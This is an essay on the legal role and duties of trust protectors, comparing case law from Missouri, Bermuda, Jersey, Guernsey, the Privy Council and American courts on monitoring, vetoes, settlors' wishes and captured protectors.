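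The trust instrument gave Ponder his authority "in a fiduciary capacity" but excused him from liability for "any action taken in good faith". It did not mention monitoring. Ponder argued that he therefore had no duty to supervise anyone, and the trial court agreed.

In *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust v. Patrick Davis, P.C.* (2009), the Missouri Court of Appeals sent the case back. Judge Don Burrell reasoned that a fiduciary owes at least loyalty and confidentiality, and that a clause protecting good-faith actions implies liability for bad-faith ones. The settlor might have expected Ponder, the protector, to dismiss a trustee working against the trust's purpose. The instrument also let Ponder block a dismissed trustee's choice of successor, which suggested a supervisory role. But Burrell called these possible inferences, and thought it unclear whether Ponder owed his duty to McLean or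 to the trust itself.

Ponder also argued that he could not have caused the loss, because McLean could have asked a court to remove the trustees. Burrell rejected this argument for lack of evidence about how and when McLean could have done so. A protector's power to remove trustees would be of little use if the beneficiary's right to go to court always excused the protector from using it.

The other two judges concurred reluctantly. Nancy Rahmeyer did not think a right to remove trustees amounted to a duty to remove them, and objected to making up a protector's duties "out of whole cloth". John Parrish pointed out that the clause gave Ponder authority and did not mention duties, and called trusts "dangerous devices" when they include new arrangements that no statute or court has defined. Parrish has a point about the drafting, because the lawyers who wrote this trust used a new title and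 left a court to work out what its holder was supposed to do.

The trial court did that in October 2011, a few days before trial. According to the Missouri Court of Appeals in *Robert T. McLean Irrevocable Trust U/A/D March 31, 1999 v. Ponder* (2013), the trial judge found that Ponder had no obligation to monitor the trustees but could not "simply ignore" conduct that threatened the trust's purposes.

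Ponder won anyway when the trial judge ended the case after hearing the trust's evidence, and the appeal judges affirmed the decision. According to a summary on the legal research site Midpage, the trust had not linked Ponder's failure to remove the trustees to any particular loss. The defence pointed to expert evidence that the money was gone before anyone warned Ponder. The trial judge had also refused to let the trust's experts, one of them apparently Alexander Bove, testify about a protector's legal duties, because those were for the court to decide.

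So in *McLean* the protector had no duty to look for problems but had to take seriously any that came to light. That is a fair reading of the instrument, since Ponder had no power to direct the trustees. But it rewards protectors for not looking. One who reads the accounts every year may become liable for ignoring problems in them, while one who never opens them can claim not to have known. The difficulty of proving causation strengthens this incentive, because less money is left to save when a warning comes late.

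Ponder also chose trustees who had a financial relationship with him, which is a better basis for a fiduciary claim than a failure to monitor. Even a protector with no duty to supervise trustees should have to choose them loyally. The original petition accused Ponder of putting the trustees' interests above McLean's, but the courts never decided whether he had.

Missouri changed its law in 2012 so that, by default, a protector is not liable for a trustee's acts and the trustee need not send the protector information unless the protector asks. These rules make it hard to argue that a protector has a general duty to monitor the trustee. They do not clearly excuse a protector who receives a warning and does nothing, because that failure to act is the protector's own.

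The Uniform Act would not have given McLean a clear answer either, because Ponder's main powers were to remove and appoint trustees, and the Act leaves both powers to older law. A settlor who wants a protector to watch the trustees should say so in the trust instrument, which should also give the protector a right to regular accounts and a fee for reading them.

### The protector who owed nothing

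The trust instrument called Ponder a fiduciary. In a Bermuda case, by contrast, the protector owed no fiduciary duty under clause 28 of the trust deed, was not accountable to anyone, and was liable only for fraud or dishonesty.

The protector was also the principal beneficiary, with an interest in 65% of a fund of about $1 billion. A relative, whom the courts did not name, had a potential right to the other 35%. Under clause 9.2, beneficiaries could not see accounts or any other information about the trust unless the trustees decided to release it and the protector consented in writing. The protector could get any of this information on request.

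The relative first asked for information in October 2009. After two years of letters, the trustees' lawyers replied that they could release nothing without the protector's consent. The protector was willing to hand over the trust deed on certain conditions but refused to release anything else. The relative went to court in December 2011 without having seen the deed.

The protector's lawyers relied on freedom of trust, the principle that settlors may choose their own terms. They added that independent accountants audited the trust every year, and that a protector with 65% of the fund could be expected to watch the trustees closely, which would also protect the beneficiary with the other 35%. This is true of a bad investment, which hurts both beneficiaries. But if the trustees treat the protector better than the other beneficiary, the protector has a strong reason to keep quiet.

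In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of an Application for Information About a Trust* (2013), the Chief Justice accepted that the settlor could give a protector control over information, but the clause doing so was valid only on the assumption that the protector would use the power for the beneficiaries. He therefore read clause 28 as shielding the protector from claims for money, not as preventing the court from questioning a veto. Otherwise, a beneficiary would have to prove that the protector had acted perversely, and might need the withheld documents to do it. The trust scholar David Hayton made the same objection in 1996.

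The Court of Appeal for Bermuda agreed in *In the matter of an Application for Information about a Trust* (2014). It held that the protector had to use the veto in the interests of the trust and its beneficiaries, despite clause 28 and the protector's own position as a beneficiary. A protector with a personal stake could not refuse consent if a protector without one would have had no good reason to. The trustees had to give the relative the accounts, subject to a confidentiality agreement.

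The judges started from what English lawyers call the irreducible core of a trust. In *Armitage v Nurse* (1998), the English judge Peter Millett held that if beneficiaries have no rights they can enforce against the trustees, there is no trust. The Bermuda judges assumed that the settlor had meant to create a valid trust and read the deed accordingly. Their reading narrowed a clause that was probably meant to be as wide as it looks. Read literally, the clause would have let one beneficiary hide a billion dollars' worth of accounts from another, and it's hard to see how anyone could have enforced such a trust.

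The protector also argued that the relative had accepted the arrangement with legal advice during a family reorganisation in 2002. The appeal judges replied that neither the relative nor the relative's Swiss lawyers had a copy of the deed then.

Clause 28 still had some effect. The protector lost control of the documents but did not have to pay damages, and nothing in the ruling suggests that they would have had to pay for an honest mistake. The appeal judges also criticised the trustees for treating the protector's refusal as final. Clause 9.2 required the trustees to make their own decision before asking for consent. The court gave the protector permission to appeal to the Privy Council.

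It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends. The veto stopped a beneficiary from holding the trustees to account, so it threatened the core of the trust in a way that a power to choose between two colleges does not. Clause 28 also did not go so far as to call the protector's powers personal, although Hayton thought a court would ignore such a label on a power over information. Bermuda had no statute limiting the beneficiaries' right to enforce the trust. Delaware has a statute that expressly allows protectors without fiduciary duties, so a court there might let the settlor go further.

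### Finding someone who will serve

The practical argument for removing the duties is that sensible people may otherwise refuse the job. A family friend who agreed to help decades ago does not want to risk their house over a clause about college. Professionals can charge for taking the risk, but the trust then has to pay their fees and insurance. If only a bad protector would accept the full duties, beneficiaries may be better off with a good one who owes them less.

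Fiduciary duties could plausibly discourage people from serving as protectors, but settlors still find trustees, who carry heavier duties. Trustees get paid, and many trust instruments excuse them from liability for honest mistakes. A settlor can offer a protector the same terms. A clause that excuses carelessness but not disloyalty removes most of the risk that would worry an honest friend asked to serve.

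Missouri's statute gives people more encouragement to serve as protectors. By default, the trust pays the protector a reasonable fee. It also covers the cost of defending lawsuits, unless there is clear and convincing evidence that the protector acted in bad faith or with reckless indifference. A beneficiary can prove a breach of duty on a lower standard, a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. A protector could therefore lose a case over an ordinary breach and still have the trust pay their lawyers. Beneficiaries may object to this, because they would be paying their own lawyers and, through the trust, the protector's.

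A protector without fiduciary duties can still end up in court. The Bermuda protector had an extremely broad exemption but still fought a case through two courts. Ponder, who had a narrower exemption, won but was a defendant on and off for about nine years.

For the college trust, the settlor could require the protector to act loyally and in good faith, excuse careless mistakes, and have the trust pay for insurance. A friend could probably accept those terms. The settlor should also state whether the protector must read the annual accounts or may wait until a beneficiary complains. Ponder's instrument made him a fiduciary and protected him when he acted in good faith, but it left that question open, and a court did not answer it until 2011.

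## May a protector overrule trustees on the merits, and in whose interest?

Trustees and a protector can disagree about a decision even when all of them are loyal and careful. Many trust instruments require the protector's consent to certain decisions but don't specify when the protector may refuse it. In March 2026 the Privy Council held that, under standard wording of this kind, a protector who is a fiduciary may refuse consent to a lawful proposal because it is a bad one. The Privy Council reversed two Bermuda courts and agreed with one in Jersey.

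### A plan to split billions

The case concerned the family behind "Operation Protector", whose two sides the courts called the A branch and the B branch. In 2017 the trustees began to plan a division of the whole fund between the branches, starting from two thirds for A and one third for B. Much of the fund's value was in shares of a company the judgments call OpCo.

Briggs and Richards list three reasons the protectors were unwilling to consent. It was unclear whether the trustees could later revoke the division. The OpCo shares might lose value if the new owners could not agree to vote together and to offer each other their shares before selling to outsiders. The protectors also thought the split was unfair.

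None of these points meant that the trustees had broken the law. In June 2020 the trustees asked the Supreme Court of Bermuda to "bless" their preliminary plan, as trustees often do before a momentous decision. The judge checks that the trustees acted in good faith, that a reasonable trustee could have reached the same decision and that no conflict of interest has tainted it, but does not decide whether the plan is the best one. In October the court approved further work on the plan, despite opposition from the B branch and the protectors.

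So an unequal split was rational, but the protectors objected. In January 2021 the trustees asked the court to define the protectors' job. Under the Narrow Role, protectors apply much the same test as a judge deciding whether to bless a decision, and must consent if a reasonable and properly informed body of trustees could have made it. Under the Wider Role, they take that into account but may still refuse if they disagree on the merits. The A branch, which stood to receive the larger share, argued for the Narrow Role, and the B branch for the Wider Role. The trustees and protectors stayed neutral.

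### Why the Bermuda courts wanted a watchdog

In the Supreme Court of Bermuda's *In the Matter of the X Trusts* (2021), Judge Ian Kawaley accepted that the consent clauses, read literally, created a veto. But he thought the rest of the instruments supported the Narrow Role. The powers to pay out capital and deal in the shares belonged to the trustees, and the protectors' consent was only an addition to those powers. If there were several protectors, they could block a decision only if they all agreed. Most of the instruments gave the protectors no indemnity against liability, which Kawaley thought professionals would usually demand before taking on major decisions.

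He also relied on legal textbooks, several of which called a protector a "watchdog" over the trustees. The Wider Role would make the protectors close to co-trustees, and he expected a drafter who wanted that unusual result to say so more clearly.

The Narrow Role also made disagreements easier to resolve. If protectors could object only to unlawful decisions, the trustees could settle a dispute by asking a judge whether the decision was lawful. Kawaley saw no straightforward way to choose between the two sides if each was entitled to its own reasonable opinion.

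He denied that this reduced protectors to a rubber stamp. They could still suggest alternatives and press the trustees to justify a plan, and trustees would usually rather negotiate than go to court. Trustees might also not need to apply to court if the protectors had already agreed. His argument holds for many small decisions, where going to court would cost more than the disagreement is worth. But the protectors' influence lasts only until the trustees decide to go to court, and in a dispute over billions of pounds the trustees had already done so.

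One English ruling, *PTNZ v AS* (2020), supported the opposite view. Master Shuman, a judge of the High Court in London, held that a protector's veto was a real veto, not just a power of review. Kawaley distinguished that case because the protector there could use the powers despite a personal interest. The English court had also not heard full argument for the review-only view. A neutral trustee's lawyer presented it only because Shuman asked him to.

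The Court of Appeal of Bermuda upheld Kawaley's decision in February 2023. Elizabeth Gloster, who wrote the main judgment, gave the example of trustees who want to pay capital to one beneficiary, M. The protectors think another beneficiary, N, should also receive some, and the trustees disagree. Both positions are reasonable, but if the protectors refuse consent, M gets nothing. Gloster thought the protectors would then have made the decision themselves, although the trust instrument gave it to the trustees.

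In Gloster's other example, trustees want to pay for a young woman to go to university. The settlor had insisted that university would be a waste of time for her and that she should receive no capital until she married. The trustees have considered this and her past irresponsible behaviour, but believe she now seriously intends to get a degree. Gloster would have found it "very surprising" if the protectors could block the payment.

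The first example shows that a veto can affect who gets money. That is a weak objection to vetoes, because a settlor who requires two parties to approve a payment must expect that sometimes they won't both approve. The second example is harder to answer, because the protectors would be enforcing a dead person's opinion of a living beneficiary.

### Why Jersey trusted the protector's judgment

The Royal Court of Jersey reached the opposite conclusion in a case about the Piedmont and Riviera trusts. *Protectors Powers* (Cooper, 2021) reports that the court circulated a draft judgment on September 28, 2021, before it knew of the ruling Kawaley had made three weeks earlier. When one of the parties told the court about that ruling, it added a postscript but did not change its mind.

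The beneficiaries in *Piedmont* agreed that the trusts should end but not on how to divide the money. Carey Olsen's *Protectors powers to consent to or veto trustee decisions* (2021) explains that the settlors had written various letters of wishes and that the beneficiaries lived in different tax systems, so equal payments would leave them with different amounts. The father of the family had once been protector but had resigned, and the court had appointed a professional company. The company would not agree to the trustees' first plan, of November 2019, but accepted another that they produced in early 2021. Some adult grandchildren argued that the company had gone beyond its role.

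The judge, Michael Birt, noted that many settlors appoint themselves or an old friend as protector. They would have little reason to do so, he reasoned, if the job were to test whether trustees had acted rationally, since a lawyer could do that better. A protector who only repeated the court's test would also be almost redundant.

Birt gave the example of trustees who agree to pay a large sum to a young grandchild, perhaps because the grandchild asked for it. A court would rarely find that decision irrational, but a settlor may well have appointed a protector to stop such payments. Under the Narrow Role the protector would be "helpless", however wrong the protector thought the payment was.

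But Birt gave protectors less freedom than trustees. The trustees make the proposal, and the protector decides only whether to consent. A protector must not reject every proposal except the one they prefer, and should often accept a decision that helps a beneficiary even if they would have chosen something better. They may explain their concerns, and the trustees may change the proposal in response.

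In practice, explaining a concern is hard to separate from insisting on a result. A protector who rejects a 60–40 split and then a 55–45 split has never demanded equal shares, but the trustees will understand that the protector wants them. A court would have to look at the letters and meetings between the protector and the trustees to see whether the protector had considered each proposal with an open mind.

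Gloster thought *Piedmont* was wrong. She said the Jersey court had heard limited argument on the point and had underestimated the value of a Narrow Role protector and the danger of deadlock.

### What the Privy Council read into silence

The Privy Council heard the B branch's appeal in November 2025 and allowed it on March 19, 2026. Briggs and Richards asked what limits the instruments and the general law placed on the protectors' power to refuse. They did not accept that the settlors must have had one of the two roles in mind.

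They began with the usual meaning of a consent requirement. If a lease requires a tenant to get the landlord's consent before keeping a pet, the landlord can refuse for almost any reason unless the lease or a statute requires the refusal to be reasonable. The trust instruments likewise required the protectors' written consent without restricting their reasons for refusing it, so on this reading the protectors too could refuse for almost any reason.

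The general law did impose limits, because everyone agreed that these protectors were fiduciaries, with the usual duties of loyalty and proper purpose. As paid professionals, they probably also had to act with reasonable care and skill. But none of these duties prevented them from considering whether a proposal was a good one, since trustees owe similar duties and routinely make such judgments.

Brian Green, the A branch's lawyer, argued that protectors' fiduciary status itself limited them to the Narrow Role. Beneficiaries of a discretionary trust have no right to a particular payment, only a right to have the trustees act lawfully. Protectors who guard those rights, he argued, can therefore check only lawfulness. Briggs and Richards replied that the beneficiaries' rights come from the whole arrangement, which includes the protectors. Green accepted that a settlor could expressly create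 the Wider Role, but his argument seemed to make that impossible.

He also argued that protectors who owe a duty to all the beneficiaries could not judge a payment that favours some of them, because only the trustees had been given authority to choose among beneficiaries. The judges answered that a fiduciary's duty depends on the job, so it allows protectors to assess such payments if that is what their job requires.

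The judges then checked this reading against the other clauses:

- **Waiver.** The protectors could give up their right of consent for one decision or permanently. The judges thought it would be strange to appoint a watchdog against unlawful conduct and let it stand down whenever it liked.
- **Disagreement between protectors.** If joint protectors could not agree, the trustees had to consult each of them but could then go ahead. Under the Narrow Role, they could do so even if one protector thought the proposal unlawful, without so much as taking legal advice.
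- **Limited scope.** The trustees needed consent only for capital payments and for decisions about certain shareholdings, major matters on which a settlor might want a second opinion. A settlor worried about unlawful conduct would probably have wanted a check on much more.

Gloster had read the first two clauses as signs that the protectors' role was minor. The clause on disagreement supports the Privy Council much better, because people can reasonably differ about who should get money, but a breach of trust is a breach even if only one of two protectors notices it. The waiver clause is weaker evidence, because it would also be odd to value the protectors' judgment highly and let them stop using it forever.

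The judges also rejected an implied term. A court adds one only if the document would not work without it or the term is too obvious to need stating. The trusts could operate under the Wider Role, and the Narrow Role was not obvious, since experienced judges had disagreed about it. The judges therefore treated the absence of any further limit as deliberate.

"Deliberate" may be too strong a word. The consent wording was standard in the mid-1990s, and the people who copied it may never have thought about the difference between the two roles. But courts interpret a trust instrument by what its words would mean to a reasonable reader, not by what its drafters privately thought. The ruling also gives future drafters a simple rule. Shelley White, a lawyer at the firm Walkers, told The Royal Gazette that settlors who want only a watchdog will need to say so in the trust instrument. Settlors who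 have already died cannot do this, so some protectors may have more power than their trustees had assumed.

Most specialists had expected or at least wanted this result. Briggs and Richards list six articles on the question, five of which supported the Wider Role. One author on each side had argued the point in *Piedmont*, so specialist opinion was not entirely detached.

### What happens in a deadlock?

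The A branch warned that the Wider Role would lead to delay, expense and deadlock. Briggs and Richards noted that the branch had no evidence of how trusts with such protectors worked in practice, and thought any extra cost would be small compared with the size of these trusts. They accepted the risk of deadlock as part of the design, because the veto was meant to stop major transactions that the protectors thought inappropriate. Trustees and protectors still have a duty to look for common ground.

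The ruling did not decide whether the two-to-one split was fair. The protectors could still refuse the trustees' plan nine years after the trustees began work on it.

Courts can overturn a protector's refusal that is irrational or made for an improper purpose. Their power is less clear when the trustees and the protector disagree and both have good reasons. Birt thought a court might be able to step in if the deadlock was seriously harming the beneficiaries, as it can when trustees who must act together cannot agree, but he left the question open.

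The B branch's lawyer in Bermuda, Simon Taube, suggested using existing statutes. English law lets a court authorise a transaction that trustees lack the power to make, if it is "expedient" for the trust as a whole. This covers the management of property, such as a sale of shares, and Bermuda's version can also cover payments to beneficiaries. But if a court uses these statutes readily, the protector's veto becomes little more than a right to make the trustees go to court, which was the complaint about the Narrow Role.

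A 2024 Jersey case, *Representation of Summit Services*, shows how a court might handle such a dispute. Holland and Walton, of the law firm Stewarts, describe trusts worth about £75 million whose settlor had died in 1991. One of the settlor's sons, whom the court called MJ, had also died, and the three branches of his family could not agree on their shares. Two branches wanted to follow what they said were their father's wishes, give the third a fixed £1.8 million and divide the rest between themselves. The trustee decided on three equal shares. The protector, a company run by the son of the settlor's family friend, refused to consent.

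The court approved the equal split. MJ had been neither a settlor nor a beneficiary, and the settlor's letter of wishes did not mention the cultural rules that supposedly favoured an unequal split. But the court would not order the protector to consent. It advised the protector to consider whether the trustee's decision served the beneficiaries as a whole, not how the protector would have used the trustee's power. If the protector still refused after considering the matter properly, the court could send both sides back to talk or direct the protector how to act.

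That advice resembles Birt's version of the Wider Role, though the Jersey court declined to choose between the roles while the Bermuda appeal was pending. The court also claimed it could direct a protector who has acted properly, which goes further than Birt did. Briggs and Richards did not rule on that power. If other courts accept it, a Wider Role protector's reasonable refusal will stand only until a judge decides that the deadlock has lasted too long.

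The X Trusts instruments also provided that, if there were no protectors, the trustees could act as if the consent requirement did not exist. This clause prevents a vacancy from blocking actions that need consent, but it also gives anyone who supports the trustees' plan a reason to hope that the protectors all resign.

### From a veto to a power to amend

The 2026 decision depended on the wording of particular instruments and concerned fiduciary protectors with a veto. The court did not decide what a protector may do with a power to amend.

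Suppose the trustee of the college trust also has discretion to pay out capital, and proposes to give a 19-year-old grandchild $500,000 to open a restaurant. A protector with a veto on the same terms as in the X Trusts could refuse because the grandchild has never worked in a restaurant. The money would stay in the trust, and the trustee could propose a smaller sum or a later date. A protector with power to amend could instead write a rule that no grandchild receives capital before age 35. That rule would bind future trustees and affect grandchildren the protector had never considered.

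The court's method should still apply to a power to amend. A judge would read the words that grant the power, add whatever fiduciary duties apply and be slow to invent further limits. The Narrow Role would make little sense here, because the protector starts the change, there may be no trustee's decision to review, and choosing new terms requires considering whether they are good.

But the veto has a safeguard that the amending power lacks. The trustees and protectors must both agree to a payment, so a bad protector can block one but cannot make one. An amendment may need only the protector's signature, so courts have more reason to examine its purpose. In *Grand View*, the Privy Council had already suggested a strong presumption that a power to amend is not for changing a trust's purpose.

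American courts do not have to follow the Privy Council, and many American protectors hold powers under statutes that Bermuda lacks. But the Privy Council's reasoning resembles that in *Minassian*, where the Florida judges gave effect to a protector's wide express power and did not limit it to changes a court would have made.

### The "living guardian" of the settlor's wishes

A protector who may judge the merits needs to know whose idea of a good result counts. In 2012 the Royal Court of Jersey removed a protector who had misjudged this, after most of the adult beneficiaries of two trusts, known as the A and B Trusts, asked it to. Mondaq's *Removal of a trust protector* reports that the settlor had died and the protector had come to see himself as the person who would carry on the settlor's plans.

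The judge, Howard Page, found that relations had broken down beyond repair. He traced the trouble to the protector's belief that he was "the living guardian and enforcer" of the settlor's wishes, which Page called misconceived. Since a letter of wishes does not bind trustees, Page reasoned that a protector with limited powers could only try to ensure that the trustees had given it proper regard. The protector's "paramount duty" was to the beneficiaries from the day he accepted the office.

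Page's view is almost the opposite of Philip Ruce's description of a protector as the settlor's "living embodiment". If Page is right, a protector who tells the trustees that the settlor "would never have allowed this" has given them a reason to reconsider, but not a reason to stop.

The protector's own evidence was more moderate than the judge's phrase suggests. He said he had to ensure that the settlors' wishes were followed "in principle", but with an overriding concern to use discretion wisely as circumstances changed. He also accepted that he should act in the beneficiaries' best interests. Ogier, an offshore law firm, points out that he never claimed protecting the settlors' wishes was his only role. Many protectors would probably describe their job similarly.

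His conduct also counted against him. The judge found that he had been too active in managing the trusts and had taken indefensible positions on who should succeed him. According to a Law Journals summary, he told the court that he felt no hostility towards the beneficiaries but attacked them vigorously during the lawsuit. The case shows that a protector's belief in the settlor's plan can lead to such conduct when most of the family disagrees, but not that a court would remove him for the belief alone.

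Gloster later used Page's words to support the Narrow Role. She reasoned that if a protector's duty is to see that trustees consider the settlor's wishes, the protector's job is done once they have. Briggs and Richards thought she had taken the passage too far, because Page had described the most a protector owes to the settlor's wishes, not everything a protector may consider. A protector who cannot enforce those wishes can still refuse consent because a proposal is bad for the beneficiaries.

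### Can a protector serve both?

*Piedmont* seems to allow what Page, a judge of the same court, condemned. In the example of the young grandchild, Birt wrote that the settlor would want a protector to refuse consent so that the trust followed the settlor's wishes, which sounds like a defence of a living guardian.

The two rulings are consistent if the settlor's wishes help the protector judge what is good for the beneficiaries. A settlor who thinks a large gift at 19 would ruin a grandchild has an opinion about the grandchild's welfare. The protector can share that opinion, provided they also consider the particular grandchild, who may be unusually sensible or need the money urgently. Birt wanted protectors to know the settlor's wishes and to judge particular beneficiaries' interests soundly.

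In Gloster's university example, much depends on the protector's reason. If the protector blocks the fees because the settlor thought university would be wasted on this young woman, the protector is enforcing the settlor's opinion, which Page's ruling suggests is wrong. But if she has already dropped out of two courses and the protector honestly believes the money would do her more good in five years, the refusal is probably valid under the Wider Role, even if the settlor's warning first drew the protector's attention to the problem.

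A protector who wants to do the first thing can easily claim to be doing the second. A court could look for signs that the protector had spoken to her or asked about her plans, but a careful protector will write a letter expressing concern for her welfare. This is a weakness of the Wider Role. Under the Narrow Role, the protector's motive would matter much less, because she would get the money as long as the trustees had acted lawfully.

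The beneficiaries' interests also often fail to settle the question, because beneficiaries want different things. Any money that went to the A branch of the Bermuda family reduced what was left for the B branch, and the protectors could not work out the right split from their loyalty to both. The settlors' wishes for each branch would be an obvious guide. Briggs and Richards insist that a protector be loyal to the beneficiaries and not to anyone else, "such as the settlor", but they leave room for those wishes by suggesting that a protector may guard the beneficiaries and the settlor against decisions that stray too far from the family's expectations. The wishes can inform the protector's choice as long as the protector remains free to depart from them.

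The two are much harder to reconcile when a settlor wanted something unrelated to the beneficiaries' welfare. Joseph Pulitzer, for example, put the survival of the *World* above profit. Under Page's approach, a protector could not veto the sale of a newspaper that was ruining the family just because Pulitzer loved it. The protector would need a reason connected with the beneficiaries, or a term making the newspaper's survival one of the trust's purposes.

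American law protects the settlor's wishes more than English law does when beneficiaries want to end a trust early. Under *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), adult beneficiaries in England who together own all of a trust's property can agree to end the trust and take the money, even if the settlor would have objected. In most American states, once the settlor is dead, the material purpose rule prevents beneficiaries from doing this if it would defeat a material purpose of the trust. An American protector who opposes a unanimous request from the beneficiaries may therefore be defending a purpose that the law also protects.

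In the American cases, the judges in *Minassian* valued the protector's knowledge of what the settlor had wanted, and the removal clause in the Wellin case guarded against a protector less faithful to the father's intent. In Jersey, most of the adult beneficiaries wanted the settlor's self-appointed guardian gone, and their wish contributed to his removal.

But these American protectors were also following written terms. American law does not let a protector enforce every informal remark a settlor made, and section 808 of the Uniform Trust Code requires protectors to consider the beneficiaries' interests as well as the trust's purposes. Offshore law lets settlors define the protector's role, so a Bermuda settlor could probably direct a protector to give great weight to a letter of wishes, though the 2013 information case suggests that a court would not let this strip the beneficiaries of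 their basic rights. The two systems therefore differ most when the instrument does not mention the settlor's wishes and the whole family wants to abandon them.

Suppose the settlor of the college trust left a letter describing how the college had changed their life. Three grandchildren want to study elsewhere, and the heirs want the payments to stop. A Jersey protector should read the letter for evidence of why the settlor paid for college at all, then weigh the grandchildren's need for an education against the heirs' claim to the money. An American protector whose power is to carry out the trust's purposes might have to decide first whether sending students to that college was itself the purpose. If it was, the protector may have to refuse the amendment.

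## Who can stop a protector who is captured, hostile or absent?

A court can usually remove an obstructive protector or fill a vacancy if the protector's powers are fiduciary and somebody asks it to. A captured protector, who takes orders from somebody else, is harder to stop because the person giving the orders won't complain, the trustee may be afraid of losing the work, and other people may not know. The Wyly family set up its first offshore trusts in 1992, but a jury did not hear the case about them until 2014.

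### The Wylys' messengers

Sam and Charles Wyly were directors of four public companies, including Michaels Stores. In the 1990s they created trusts on the Isle of Man and moved share options into them in return for annuities that would start paying the brothers years later. On paper, they had given up control of the shares. The trustees were professional companies on the island. The protectors were the family's lawyer and the finance chiefs of the family office and of a related company in the Cayman Islands.

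The brothers told the protectors what they wanted, and the protectors told the trustees. Scheindlin (2014), in *Court Orders Disgorgement of Taxes Avoided in Securities Fraud Case*, found no evidence that a trustee had ever refused. In September 1998, a protector recommended putting $10 million into an investment fund. Two days later, the protector revealed that Sam's son-in-law ran the fund and that it had no prospectus. The trustee agreed to send the instructions anyway, and the next day the protector pressed the trustee for the money. The trustees also bought artwork, jewellery and furniture at the brothers' direction.

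The trustees could in theory have declined these recommendations, but the protectors could replace the trustees. Sam had joked about firing trustees who acted independently, according to testimony recounted by the US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas in *In re* (2015).

The jury found that the brothers had remained the beneficial owners of the shares and had committed securities fraud by hiding this. Scheindlin then had to decide whether the brothers should also have paid tax on the trusts' profits. American settlors generally owe this tax if they, or someone with no competing interest, can decide who benefits from the property. An exception applies when independent trustees make those decisions without anyone else's approval. The Isle of Man companies were not on the statute's list of people too close to the settlor, and the deeds gave them sole power over distributions.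 The brothers' lawyers argued that persuasion, however successful, did not count as a power.

Scheindlin rejected this because tax liability depends on what actually happens. The protectors were "all loyal Wyly agents", and through them the brothers could replace any trustee who disobeyed. She used the unpaid tax as the main measure of what the brothers had gained from the fraud. The final judgment, in February 2015, ordered Sam and the estate of Charles to hand over about $299 million. The IRS also claimed about $3.3 billion in tax and penalties from Sam and from Charles's widow in their bankruptcies. The US Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas held that Scheindlin's findings bound them both.

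The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, brought this case in 2010. No beneficiary sued. The beneficiaries were mostly the brothers' wives and children, who had little reason to object to how the trusts were run. The SEC's evidence included years of faxes and memos, and testimony from the family lawyer, one of the protectors, who settled with the SEC just before the trial. A grandchild challenging one amendment to a family trust is unlikely to have similar evidence.

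### Pugachev as his own protector

The Russian banker Sergei Pugachev left Russia for London after his bank, Mezhprom, collapsed in 2010. Russia's deposit insurance agency was among those who alleged that he had taken about $95 million of the bank's rescue funding and put it into five New Zealand trusts, according to Mondaq's *The purgative effect of the Pugachev judgment*. He was the protector of all five and one of the beneficiaries. Addleshaw Goddard's *The Pugachev tale* explains that he could dismiss trustees without cause and use his powers without regard to the other beneficiaries.

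In October 2017 the English judge Colin Birss held that Pugachev still owned everything in the trusts. He found that the deeds let Pugachev use the protector's powers in his own selfish interests, so Pugachev had never really given the property away (Erskine Chambers, *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors*, 2017). *'Trust-busting' after JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & ors* (Akkouh and Lloyd, 2018) describes the result as bare trusts, in which the trustee holds property for its one true owner. The other beneficiaries therefore had nothing, and the claimants could pursue the assets as Pugachev's own.

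Birss would also have found the trusts to be shams, documents meant to give a false impression of who owned the property. Many trust lawyers had thought such a finding almost impossible if the original trustee was an independent professional. IFC Review's *Trusts, control freakery and the dangerous game of shams* reports that the New Zealand trust company's involvement did not prevent this finding, because its principal had been reckless in failing to notice what Pugachev intended.

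Addleshaw Goddard predicted that drafters would respond by labelling protectors' powers "fiduciary". That would help against the argument about the deeds' wording, since a fiduciary cannot ignore the other beneficiaries, but it would be little help to a settlor who never meant to obey the deed. The case also suggests that a settlor who removes a protector's duties, as Delaware allows, and then becomes the protector may not have made a trust at all.

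### Who inherits the influence?

Both cases concern living settlors. Charles Wyly died in 2011, before the trial, but the jury's findings covered what he did while alive. A dead settlor cannot give orders to a protector or spend the trust's money, so this kind of capture ends at death, although the estate may still have to pay for it.

The protector stays in office, however, and the opportunity passes to whoever can choose, replace or influence the protector. Under the first group of Wyly trusts, no American beneficiary could receive a distribution until two years after the settlor's death. By then, whoever ran the family office would have had protectors used to passing on instructions. Pugachev had named his son Viktor as the next protector. Macfarlanes' *Is it a sham?* says the father's term would end automatically if he became subject to creditors' claims. If the trusts had survived, Viktor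 could presumably have used the same powers for himself.

Capture after the settlor's death may be worse for the beneficiaries. A protector who obeys a living settlor is at least carrying out the plan of the person who provided the money, but one who obeys a favoured child may be carrying out a plan the settlor would have hated. A beneficiary can capture a protector without giving any orders. If the protector of the college trust is an accountant whose biggest client is the eldest grandchild, the accountant may favour that grandchild for fear of losing the business.

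### A quarrel over $325 million

Cynthia Bernheim's grandmother negotiated with her at length before setting up the Billevese Trust in Guernsey. By the time the grandmother died in 2021, the trust had two classes of protector. The Class A protectors were former business associates of Bernheim's late grandfather. Mills & Reeve's *Protector, interrupted* (2026) explains that all the protectors had equal votes and had to decide unanimously, but that Bernheim could dismiss only those in Class B.

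The trustee wanted to restructure the trust to suit the needs of Bernheim, the only current beneficiary, and to cut running costs. This meant replacing the investment managers, in whom at least one Class A protector had a financial interest. Bernheim and the Class B protectors supported the change, but the two remaining Class A protectors refused. Collas Crill's *Trusts* (2026) reports that they would not attend a meeting unless the trustee guaranteed that some of the assets would stay with the existing managers. They also sat on the trust's investment committee and had resolved to be paid 0.1% of the fund, or about $325,000 based on its 2023 value of about $325 million.

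When Bernheim asked the protectors to step down, they replied that they did not have to "simply do what they are told", according to Mondaq. They were right, since a protector who obeyed a beneficiary's every request would be no better than the Wylys' protectors. But they were also protectors of trusts for Bernheim's estranged relatives, which gave her another reason to doubt their loyalty.

In August 2025 the Royal Court of Guernsey removed them both. The judge, Deputy Bailiff Roland, asked whether keeping them in office would prevent the trust "from being properly executed" for its beneficiaries. The test comes from *Letterstedt v Broers* (1884), a case about trustees. Jersey's court applied it to the "living guardian" of the A and B Trusts in 2012, and Guernsey followed in a 2015 case about the K Trust, as Appleby's *Royal Court of Guernsey adopts Jersey's approach for removal of a protector*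 explains. An applicant does not have to prove misconduct or exceptional circumstances, but the court must be cautious. According to Mondaq, the irretrievable breakdown between Bernheim and the Class A protectors would alone have justified removing them.

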